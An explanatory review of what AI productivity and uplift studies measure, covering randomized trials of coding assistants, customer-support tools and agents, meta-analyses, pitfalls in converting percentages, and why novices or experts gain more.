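# What AI productivity studies reveal and conceal about AI capability

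## What does an uplift study measure, and how does that differ from capability?

AI productivity studies measure how much more people, firms or economies produce when they use AI. Uplift studies, the smallest in scale, compare how well or how fast people do a task with and without an AI system. Researchers look for the same gain in firm surveys and national statistics, as higher sales, output per hour or economic growth. These figures are harder to justify as a measure of how powerful AI has become, though many readers use them that way.

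AI systems' scores on capability tests have risen steeply. In October 2023, GPT-4 solved 1.74% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% of a checked subset, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, though it scored only 80.0% on a newer version that is harder to memorize. The gains in company accounts and economic data are muted and difficult to measure, according to *Frontier Radar #2*, from the technology news site The Decoder. This contrast raises the questions of whether productivity figures must rise when capability does, and what flat figures imply about capability.

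### The basic terms

*Capability* is what an AI system can do on a task under good conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly. A model that can draft a sound contract when given every relevant fact has that capability even if no law firm uses it.

*Uplift* is the change in a person's performance that access to AI causes. If a translator needs 60 minutes for a page without AI and 40 minutes with it, the uplift is a saving of 20 minutes. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the word a misnomer because some studies find that people do no better with AI.

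The 60 minutes in that example are a *counterfactual*, what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe it directly, because the translator can translate a page for the first time only once. A *randomized trial* estimates it by assigning AI at random to people or tasks, so that AI is the only systematic difference between the groups. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) randomly split 95 freelance programmers into a group with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and a group without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomized tasks instead. Its 16 developers listed 246 pieces of real work, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each.

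A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that describes its uncertainty. According to the US Census Bureau's *A Basic Explanation of Confidence Intervals*, the correct interpretation is that if researchers repeated the whole procedure indefinitely, 90% of their 90% intervals would contain the true value. A trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. When an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with AI making no difference.

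*Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates both with a trench-digging example. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labor productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers, so Alice and Bob have equal total factor productivity. Carlos's two workers dig a mile and a half a day with the same machine. His total factor productivity is higher, perhaps because he schedules the work better.

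### From a capable model to a productivity figure

Suppose Nadia, a claims analyst at an insurance company, writes ten reports in a 40-hour week. For each one, she spends two hours studying the file and two hours writing. A new model can draft these reports well enough to cut the writing to half an hour, so she could do that part of the job four times as fast.

An analyst first needs access to the model, and her employer may forbid it or pay for an older one. Even in a trial, the developers whom Becker and colleagues studied could ignore the AI on any task where they expected no help from it, so the trial estimated the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it. Applying a figure for users to all workers exaggerates the effect. Survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which The Decoder reports, put the time saved at about 5.4% of working hours among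 people who use generative AI and 1.4% across the whole workforce. And if the keenest analysts adopt the tool first, a comparison of users with non-users mixes the effect of their keenness with the effect of the AI, which statisticians call a selection effect.

People with access to a capable model can still gain little from it if they don't use it well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, models that were current in 2024. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better.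 The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, in part because users left out symptoms, and many users then failed to pick the right suggestion from those on the screen. Newer models may ask better questions, so the loss may not be the same size with them. A test that gives the model a complete file would overstate the gain for Nadia, who has to decide what to tell the model.

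The choice of task also affects the measured uplift. The programmers in the Copilot trial all wrote one small web server and could see the automatic tests. Becker and colleagues point out that such an exercise is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the text on which the model trained. Likewise, a gain on routine claims would exaggerate the gain on Nadia's hardest files. Her work also changes once the model makes some of it faster. She may add to every report a chart that nobody reads and that would have taken an hour to make by hand. A researcher who asks how long this week's work would have taken without AI will count the charts as a large saving, but one who times only last year's tasks will miss any useful new work. For this reason, METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. METR's *Exploratory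 transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on work that seven staff members did with an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

Nadia must also check what the model writes. This takes half an hour, which raises the time per report from two and a half hours to three and lowers her speedup from 1.6 times to 1.33. If she skips the check, her own gain looks bigger, but the work of finding and fixing errors falls to someone else. In a survey by BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, as reported by The Decoder, 40% of workers had received AI-generated material in the past month that looked plausible but needed repair, and each incident took up nearly two hours. A study that times only the sender doesn't count those hours.

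Nadia could finish 13 reports a week at three hours each, but a company lawyer has to sign every report and has time for only 11. Counting her drafts would show a third more work, while the company gets only a tenth more signed reports. Software teams have run into the same delay at review. *Vibe Coding* recounts that the analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers and found that individual gains persisted, while code-review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster.

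Counts of code can be misread in the same way. Contributors at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But if each line is as good and as concise as before, a researcher's output more than doubles in all of Kwa's models.

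The last step leads to sales and GDP. Nadia's employer sells policies, and an eleventh report raises sales only if quicker settlement attracts customers. Otherwise the company gains only if it pays for fewer hours, and it may not cut any. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, so labor productivity doesn't change if Nadia spends the time she saves idle at her desk. The Bureau also excludes general government from its business-sector output, so an identical gain in a tax office would not appear there. Gains that do appear can have other causes. If the insurer hired better analysts in the same year, its accounts would not separate their contribution from the model's. Economists saw the same gap between a visible technology and missing gains with computers, and call it the Solow paradox.

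### Helping a person and doing the work alone

A system can provide uplift only if a person is doing the work. It can be too unreliable to work alone and still help, as long as its user can easily catch the mistakes. In the medical trial, however, the models did well alone but added nothing to what people achieved. Bean and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model barely outperformed doctors without one, while the model by itself beat both groups. A system can therefore provide little uplift and still be highly capable of automation, which means doing a task with little or no human involvement.

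Comparing task times with and without AI becomes less meaningful once an agent does the whole job. The payments company Stripe reports more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code. People spend no time writing those changes, and dividing by a time close to zero makes the speed gain arbitrarily large. People still spend time on instructions and review, but that time is hard to record. In METR (2026), a February update on a second trial with developers, some participants said they could not easily report their hours because they worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

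### What each kind of evidence observes

Each method catches the work at a different point between the model and the economy.

| Evidence | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) | How well an AI system performs under set conditions | Users, unclear instructions, tasks that are hard to score |
| Randomized trial | The difference in time, quality or output that AI access causes | People who refuse to work without AI, tasks outside the study, later models |
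| Work records | Code merged, cases closed, conversations with AI tools | The counterfactual, and the value of what people produced |
| Survey | What workers or managers believe they gain, in jobs no trial covers | Whether the belief is right, and the people who do not reply |
| Firm accounts | Revenue, costs, staff numbers | Which part of a change came from AI |
| National statistics | Output and hours across large parts of the economy | The cause of a change, and gains outside measured output |

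The gap between capability and uplift can be large. Bean and colleagues tested their models on medical exam questions about the same conditions and, in several cases, the models scored above 80% while people using them scored below 20%. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful a system will be. Survey answers tend to be optimistic. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied. In Becker and colleagues' trial, developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time they took by 20%, although it had increased it by 19%.

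### Converting the percentages

Some studies report the change in time and others report the change in speed, so the same result can appear as different numbers. Let *r* be the time a task takes with AI divided by the time it takes without. The change in time is *r* − 1, and the relative speed is 1/*r*. Nadia took three hours instead of four, so *r* = 0.75, which is 25% less time and 1.33 times the speed.

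| Wording | *r* | Change in time | Speed | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "19% longer" | 1.19 | +19% | 0.84 times | −16% |
| "18% less time" | 0.82 | −18% | 1.22 times | +22% |
| "1.2 times as fast" | 0.83 | −17% | 1.2 times | +20% |
| "26% more tasks" in the same hours | 0.79 | −21% | 1.26 times | +26% |
| "55.8% less time" | 0.44 | −55.8% | 2.26 times | +126% |

The bottom row is the Copilot trial, in which programmers took 71.17 minutes on average with the tool and 160.89 without. Peng and colleagues call this "55.8% faster" and a 55.8% increase in productivity, but 55.8% is the cut in time, which means output per hour rose by 126%. Their confidence interval is wide, running from a 21% to an 89% cut in time, or from 1.27 to about 9 times as fast.

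Specialists make this mistake too. *Vibe Coding* describes a 26% rise in completed tasks, found in a field experiment, as roughly half the Copilot result. When both are measured as output per hour, the gains are 26% in the field experiment and 126% in the Copilot study, so the ratio is closer to a fifth.

The sign of an estimate can also be misread. METR reported a "speedup of -18%" for the developers who returned for its second trial, meaning they took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. *Vibe Coding* calls this essentially unchanged from the first trial's 19% slowdown, apparently because it takes the minus sign to mean a slowdown. The estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, though the interval still includes no effect.

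### When a better model leaves the figures flat

Suppose next year's model halves Nadia's drafting time again, to fifteen minutes. A report now takes her two and three-quarter hours, so her speed rises from 1.33 to 1.45 times what it was before AI. The company still issues 11 reports a week, because the lawyer still signs 11. Capability can therefore rise without changing the firm's figures, so flat figures are poor evidence that models have stopped improving. A flat result in a trial of drafting alone would be much better evidence, because it wouldn't depend on the lawyer or customers, though it would still depend on Nadia's skill with the tool.

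Measured output can also rise when the model's capability hasn't changed. If the insurer hires a second lawyer, output goes from 11 reports to 14 with the same model.

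## What have randomized trials found on average?

Most randomized trials have found that people work faster or produce more with AI. The gains range from negligible to very large, and most of the models tested are now several generations old. The most often quoted figures, 55.8% and 26%, come from two studies of GitHub Copilot. Both tested early versions, which suggested code as the programmer typed.

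### The two Copilot studies

Peng and colleagues, three of whom worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, ran their trial in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. The tool then used Codex, an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3. Each freelancer earned between $20 and $160, depending on speed. Timing started when a programmer received a copy of the template and stopped when the code first passed all twelve automatic tests. This measures speed precisely, but not whether the code was secure or easy to maintain.

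The averages also cover only the people who finished. Of the 45 programmers with Copilot and the 50 without, 35 in each group completed the task and the survey, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable despite random assignment. On average, participants in both groups guessed that Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity by 35%. They underestimated the effect, unlike the developers in METR's trial, who overestimated it.

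The 26% figure comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which combined trials of developers doing their ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between September 2022 and December 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before their colleagues. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a code base, that each developer completed per week. Across 4,867 developers, this number rose by 26.08% among those who used Copilot. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance, was 10.3 percentage points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

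The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. The average gives more weight to more precise estimates, so Microsoft's gets nearly two thirds of the weight. The manufacturer had the most developers, but its estimate gets only about 6% because its staff all gained access within weeks of each other, which made the estimate less precise. Cui and colleagues left out a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

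Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later brought the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore divided the difference in output by the difference in adoption. If an invitation raises adoption by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the estimated gain for adopters is 25%. The 26% figure estimates the gain for developers who used Copilot, not for the whole staff, and it may not apply to people who would adopt it only if required to.

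Other measures from the same trials gave different results. Commits, the smaller changes developers save as they work, rose by 14%, though the confidence interval includes zero. Builds, or attempts to compile the code, rose by 38%. At Accenture, the build success rate fell by 17%, perhaps because developers tried suggestions to see whether they worked. Reviewers at Microsoft, however, approved changes more often than before.

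*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial of Google's internal coding tools, found that developers worked about 21% faster with AI. According to *Vibe Coding*, every study that extended the first Copilot result to a broader population has found a smaller gain.

### Trials from 2026

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the best-known productivity studies, including Noy and Zhang's on professional writing and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's on customer support. According to the paper, all of these studies tested tools that complete text or hold a conversation. Trials of agents are still rare.

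One of the largest trials took place at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site that Alibaba owns. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed 647 customer service workers there in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that answered standard enquiries by itself, while they handled the remaining chats. The other 345 answered everything themselves. The agent shortened chats and made little difference to how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers rated the chats it handled substantially lower. Supervisors could step in successfully when the agent met a technical problem it couldn't solve. They did worse once a customer was already angry, partly because they sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Their pay for these chats depended on volume, which may have given them little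 reason to try harder.

The workers also gave more attention to the chats that the agent could not take, and those chats went better. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality. The agent was eligible for fewer than 10% of chats, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if it took most of the work.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a chatbot by having 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that would supply only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Their advantage mostly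 disappeared when everyone had to extend the website using only the chatbot. The study had no group without AI, in part because the researchers expected its members to use ChatGPT anyway. It therefore measured the agent's advantage over a deliberately limited chatbot, which is smaller than the agent's uplift over working without AI if the chatbot helped students, and larger if it hindered them.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) randomly paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI to produce advertisements. A literature review by aleximas, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that the human–AI pairs were about 73% more productive per worker on advertising text, while human pairs made better images. If only people count as workers, a human–AI pair that matched the output of two people would show a 100% gain per worker, so a 73% gain means that each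 human–AI pair produced somewhat less than two people did.

Conversational tools also gave mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) tested a GPT-4.1 assistant with 1,174 adults in Argentina who worked on a business problem. As aleximas reports, the assistant raised scores by 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations, depending on education, a very large effect. The task suited a language model unusually well because it gave participants all the information they needed and required no industry knowledge. In a trial that Anthropic published, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance, and scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others.

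A much larger trial tested AI for breast cancer screening rather than a chatbot or an agent. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. According to aleximas, radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI (61,248 versus 109,692), and screening found more cancers (338 versus 262).

More evidence on agents is coming. Anthropic is running a randomized experiment that gives social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code, but has so far described only the opening survey. A Harvard Business School team registered *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* for February 2026 to compare ways of building agents in a large company.

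By the time such results appear, newer models are usually available. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes another trial at Taobao, in which some of the 5,940 new customer service workers received suggested replies from an AI assistant. The trial ended more than two years before the paper came out.

| Trial | AI tested | Trial ended | Paper dated | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot with Codex | June 2022 | February 2023 | 8 months |
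| Cui and colleagues | Copilot of 2022–2023 | December 2023 | June 2025 (revised version) | 18 months |
| *Generative AI in Action* | Assistant that suggests replies | February 2024 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Wang and colleagues | Alibaba's customer service agent | August 2024 | May 2026 | 21 months |

Readers who assume that a paper tested the latest AI at the time of publication will think AI is one or two years less capable than it is. The delay is often even longer, because a trial can begin with a model that is already old. For example, Balepur and colleagues' paper appeared in July 2026, 15 months after GPT-4.1 was released.

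### Combining the studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 programming studies that came out between 2022 and 2025. Ten of the studies were randomized. To combine results measured in minutes, commits and lines of code, it converted each one to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled effect was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If performance follows a bell curve, an average programmer with AI did about as well as one at the 63rd percentile without it.

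The results behind that average varied widely. The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between results is more than chance, was 99%. If the paper's estimate of the spread is right, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6, a serious loss, to 1.3, a very large gain. The setting explained roughly a third of the variation. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in company studies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not distinguishable from zero.

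Part of this gap may come from the unit of measurement. A laboratory gives everyone the same short task, so people's results differ less than they do in a company, where some developers write code all week and others hardly any. The same percentage gain therefore produces a larger *g* in the laboratory. Before the trial at Microsoft, developers in the control group averaged 9.4 commits a week, with a standard deviation of 14.9. Cui and colleagues estimated an 18% rise there, which comes to 1.7 commits, or a *g* of only about 0.12.

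Publication bias could also inflate the average. If researchers tend to shelve disappointing results, the small studies that get published will show unusually large effects, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Egger's test, which looks for this pattern, clearly detected it, but the trim-and-fill method, which estimates how many studies are missing, found none. Maier and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect real differences between settings, which is plausible given how much the laboratory results stand out. Sixteen estimates are too few to settle the matter. More worryingly, the estimates with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08, against 0.50 for the rest, although this difference could also be due to chance.

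Many of the estimates behind the pooled figure also come from older models. Maier and colleagues identify the model used for 11 of the 16 estimates, and nine of those 11 used GPT-3.5 or an earlier model.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, decided that such pooling was not feasible. They counted 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it in 45 papers on coding assistants, and a typical study used five. The 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity used 91 between them. Even for the time to finish a task, some papers reported seconds, while others reported a percentage change or a rating on a scale. Some measures that sound interchangeable are not, since a tool may shorten the wait for a reviewer's approval but lengthen the wait until the code is merged.

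The choice of measure also affects how good AI looks. Wittig and colleagues found that 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of results based on objective measures. Some questionnaires could hardly detect harm, because a developer who disagrees that "my productivity is improved" might have seen no change or might have slowed down.

Maier and colleagues avoided some of these problems by excluding self-reports and choosing one measure per study, but the choice of measure affects the result. For Cui and colleagues' trials, they list the 14% rise in commits rather than the well-known 26% rise in pull requests. Their analysis is decent evidence that coding assistants helped on average in the situations that researchers studied, but a company can't use it to predict how much it would gain.

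### Why a trial can mislead

Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run or were running uplift studies. Most worked in the United States, only one worked at an AI company, and biology was the most common subject of their studies. The paper groups the difficulties they reported by three kinds of validity.

*Construct validity* is how well the things a study uses or measures represent the idea they are supposed to. Pull requests, for example, are a poor measure of useful work if developers start splitting their work into smaller pieces. *Internal validity* is whether the AI really caused the difference between the groups. The first Copilot trial's internal validity is at some risk because programmers dropped out. *External validity* is whether the result holds for other people, tasks and times. The blog Conversable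 Economist points out that researchers tend to study jobs in which AI seems likely to help, so their averages do not extend to the whole economy.

AI puts unusual pressure on all three, first because a model can change during a study. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity trial, noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name hadn't changed, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of two systems. If it reaches only some participants, people in the AI group no longer all receive the same treatment. Providers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available until a study ends. Without that guarantee, a realistic trial that follows work for months is more likely to be affected by an update than a laboratory study that lasts an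 afternoon.

It is also difficult to keep a control group from using AI, because people can get it elsewhere. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 40 minutes with it, and 30% of the control group secretly uses it. The control group will average 54 minutes, so the measured saving will be 14 minutes instead of 20. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty at the end so that participants could admit to cheating. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group wanted the tool.

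Even when participants follow the rules, it is hard to track progress across successive trials because their control groups are allowed different kinds of help. Some studies allow only internet search, while others allow different software or help from human experts. If a task takes 60 minutes without AI, 40 minutes with an old model and 30 minutes with a new one, the old model makes people 1.5 times as fast as those without AI, and the new model makes them twice as fast. But a trial of the new model that let its control group use the old one would report that people worked only 1.33 times as fast, a smaller uplift than the old model showed against no AI.

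Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected little uplift from complete novices but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand (2026) reports a randomized experiment on people teaching themselves a technical subject. AI raised their performance on average, and skill in getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained. Grades and prior knowledge did not. In a small trial, a few more skilled users in one group could shift the result noticeably. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and randomize within each level of it, or they can train everyone first. A trial that trains everyone measures how much AI could help practiced users rather than how much it helps typical ones. That is closer to a measure of capability, but most trials do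 not provide it.

### The materials science study

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had supposedly rolled out an AI materials-design tool to its research teams in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the work, and it became a standard citation for the claim that AI speeds up science.

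In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the public server hosting it. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university by then. MIT did not explain what its review had found, citing student privacy.

Random assignment protects a study against selection effects but not against unreliable data. The materials paper did not name the company, so readers could not check the data with it. Replication would have been a better safeguard than a prestigious university or famous admirers. Maier and colleagues still found a positive average effect, between 0.24 and 0.38, whichever single study they removed from their analysis, but people who had relied on the materials paper had no comparable trial to use instead.

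## Do novices or experts gain more?

In most studies that gave everyone the same kind of task, the least skilled people gained the most from AI. Skilled people gained little, and some did slightly worse. But the more skilled gained more in a study of small-business owners in Kenya, who could ask an AI for any advice and had to decide which of it to follow. A study's average gain therefore depends on who took part and what they had to do, as well as on the AI.

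### Customer support and writing

The best-known evidence comes from a large American company that sells business software. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 of the company's customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat. A tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. The main outcome was the number of problems a worker solved per hour.

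The first version of the paper reported that workers solved 14% more problems per hour on average, and that novices and low-skilled workers solved 34% more. A November 2024 revision puts the average at 15% and divides the workers into fifths by their earlier speed, success rate and customer satisfaction. The lowest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour. The highest fifth solved about as many as before, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

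Experience affected the gains separately from skill. Workers in their first month gained about 0.7 solved problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New workers who had the tool from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and managers chose who trained on it first. Only a pilot with about 50 workers was randomized. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting access with the change among workers who had no access in the same months. Workers who eventually got the tool were solving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, against 1.7 for those who never got it, so comparing the two groups' output directly would overstate the gain. Adjusting only for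 date and location gives a gain of 24%, but comparing workers with their own earlier output and allowing for their growing experience lowers it to 15%. The lower estimate still assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the tool.

Noy and Zhang's 2023 experiment doesn't need that assumption, because they randomly assigned access to ChatGPT. They gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases. According to aleximas, people with ChatGPT finished 0.8 standard deviations faster, and evaluators who didn't know who had used it rated their texts 0.4 standard deviations higher. The weaker writers gained the most, and less experienced developers also gained more in the Copilot trials that Cui and colleagues combined.

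*Generative AI in Action* reports a randomized counterpart to the customer support study, a trial of suggested replies at Taobao. Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by only 0.04 points overall on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for workers who had been in the lowest fifth by rating, but fell by 0.28 points for those in the highest fifth. The top workers' customers also became slightly more likely to return with the same problem within three days.

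The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. The five groups' effects, weighted equally, average roughly 0.16 points, about four times the overall effect. Regression to the mean could also exaggerate the spread. Some workers land in the bottom fifth because of an unlucky month, and their ratings would have recovered anyway, while some in the top fifth would have slipped. Comparing workers who had the assistant with workers in the same fifth who didn't removes this problem, but comparing them with the whole control group does not. Everyone in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, so its "top performers" were talented newcomers rather than veterans.

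### Why beginners might gain more

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best workers. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. For instance, good support workers ask more questions before they propose a solution, which helps them avoid fixing the wrong problem. A new worker who hasn't learned this gets the questions as suggested replies, while a top worker gets suggestions they would have written anyway.

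Several findings fit this account. After the tool arrived, low-skilled workers began to write more like high-skilled ones. Workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Gains were also largest on moderately rare problems, which a worker seldom sees but which appeared often enough in the tool's training data.

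Crashes provided a more direct test. When the tool stopped working, people who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. If the tool had merely been doing part of the job for them, their speed should have returned to its earlier level. The improvement was larger for people who had used the tool longer, and workers who had usually ignored its suggestions did not improve. Crashes were rare, however, and the chats that came in during them may have been unusual.

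A less flattering explanation is that a fixed task leaves experts little room to improve. If evaluators mark a press release out of ten, a writer who scores nine without AI can gain at most one point, while a writer who scores four can gain six. A model that wrote perfect press releases would bring everyone to ten, and the weaker writer would gain more even if the model had learned nothing from good writers. Customer support has similar limits. Alibaba's rules fixed which remedies its workers could offer, and the trial's researchers suggest that this is why customers returned with the same problem as often as before. On this view, a small gain for experts mostly reflects the limits of the task and is weak evidence of whether the model could help them with something harder.

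A ceiling can explain why top workers gained nothing, but not why their quality fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's replies distracted these workers or tempted them to send an adequate answer when they could have written a better one. Overreliance seems a less likely cause at Taobao, where the top fifth of workers used the assistant in 18% of chats and the bottom fifth in 39%. Using it seems to have led the top workers to spend longer in other customers' chats before returning, and they answered more slowly later in a conversation. The researchers think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well, though they did not test that explanation experimentally.

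AI can also make up for a missing skill without teaching it. In the Argentine trial of a business assistant, better-educated participants outscored less-educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations without AI but by only 0.14 with it. However, aleximas reports that in a follow-up exercise that everyone did without AI, the gap was only modestly smaller than it had been initially.

### When users have to judge the answers

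*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. About half, chosen at random, received a business adviser built on GPT-4, which they could ask about anything over WhatsApp. The others received a standard training guide, which almost nobody mentioned afterwards. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit over the next two months.

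The adviser had no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, and the rest did about 8% worse. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10%. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, because the confidence interval for the stronger businesses just includes zero. The researchers had planned the comparison between the two groups in advance, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if both groups responded alike.

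Otis and colleagues looked for a difference between what stronger and weaker owners asked the AI and found none, although *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (aleximas, 2026) attributes the split to weaker owners bringing it harder and vaguer problems. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar advice. A program trained to tell from the messages alone whether the sender was a high or low performer did no better than guessing.

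Weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice. Each owner received about two dozen suggestions on average, many more than anyone could carry out. About 51% of weaker owners with the adviser reported cutting prices or paying for advertising, compared with 39% of weaker owners without it. Such moves reduce profit unless they bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or gaming equipment to rent out in an internet café. The researchers analyzed the texts after seeing the main result, so the analysis offers a well-supported guess at the cause but doesn't test it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, draws the practical lesson in a Columbia Business School article: "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

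Even when someone else sets the task, people have to judge whether the AI is right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Aleximas reports that on tasks GPT-4 handled well, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher in quality. On tasks beyond the model's ability, they performed 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers. The consultants were equally skilled and the model was the same, so testing only one kind of task would have shown either a large benefit or a serious harm.

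Otis and colleagues use this contrast to reconcile their result with the earlier ones. If nearly all of a model's suggestions are good, as with routine support questions, a novice does well by accepting them without knowing why they work. Accepting suggestions hurts everyone if nearly all of them are bad. The Kenyan owners got a mixture of good and bad suggestions, so those who could already tell them apart benefited. Freedom to choose the questions matters mainly because it produces such a mixture, on problems that have no set standard for judging answers.

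Newer models can do many things that GPT-4 couldn't, and they might give struggling businesses fewer harmful suggestions. Poor judgment would then hurt owners less, but it would still matter as long as the right advice depends on facts about the business that the owner hasn't told the model.

Results in software development are less consistent. In Paradis and colleagues' trial of Google's coding tools, more experienced developers gained more, contrary to the usual pattern. aleximas suggests that they were better at checking the AI's code and fitting it into a larger program. That is plausible, but less experienced developers gained more in the first Copilot trial, which also required fitting suggestions into a program. Automatic tests in that trial flagged errors immediately, so developers may not have needed the judgment that Google's developers did.

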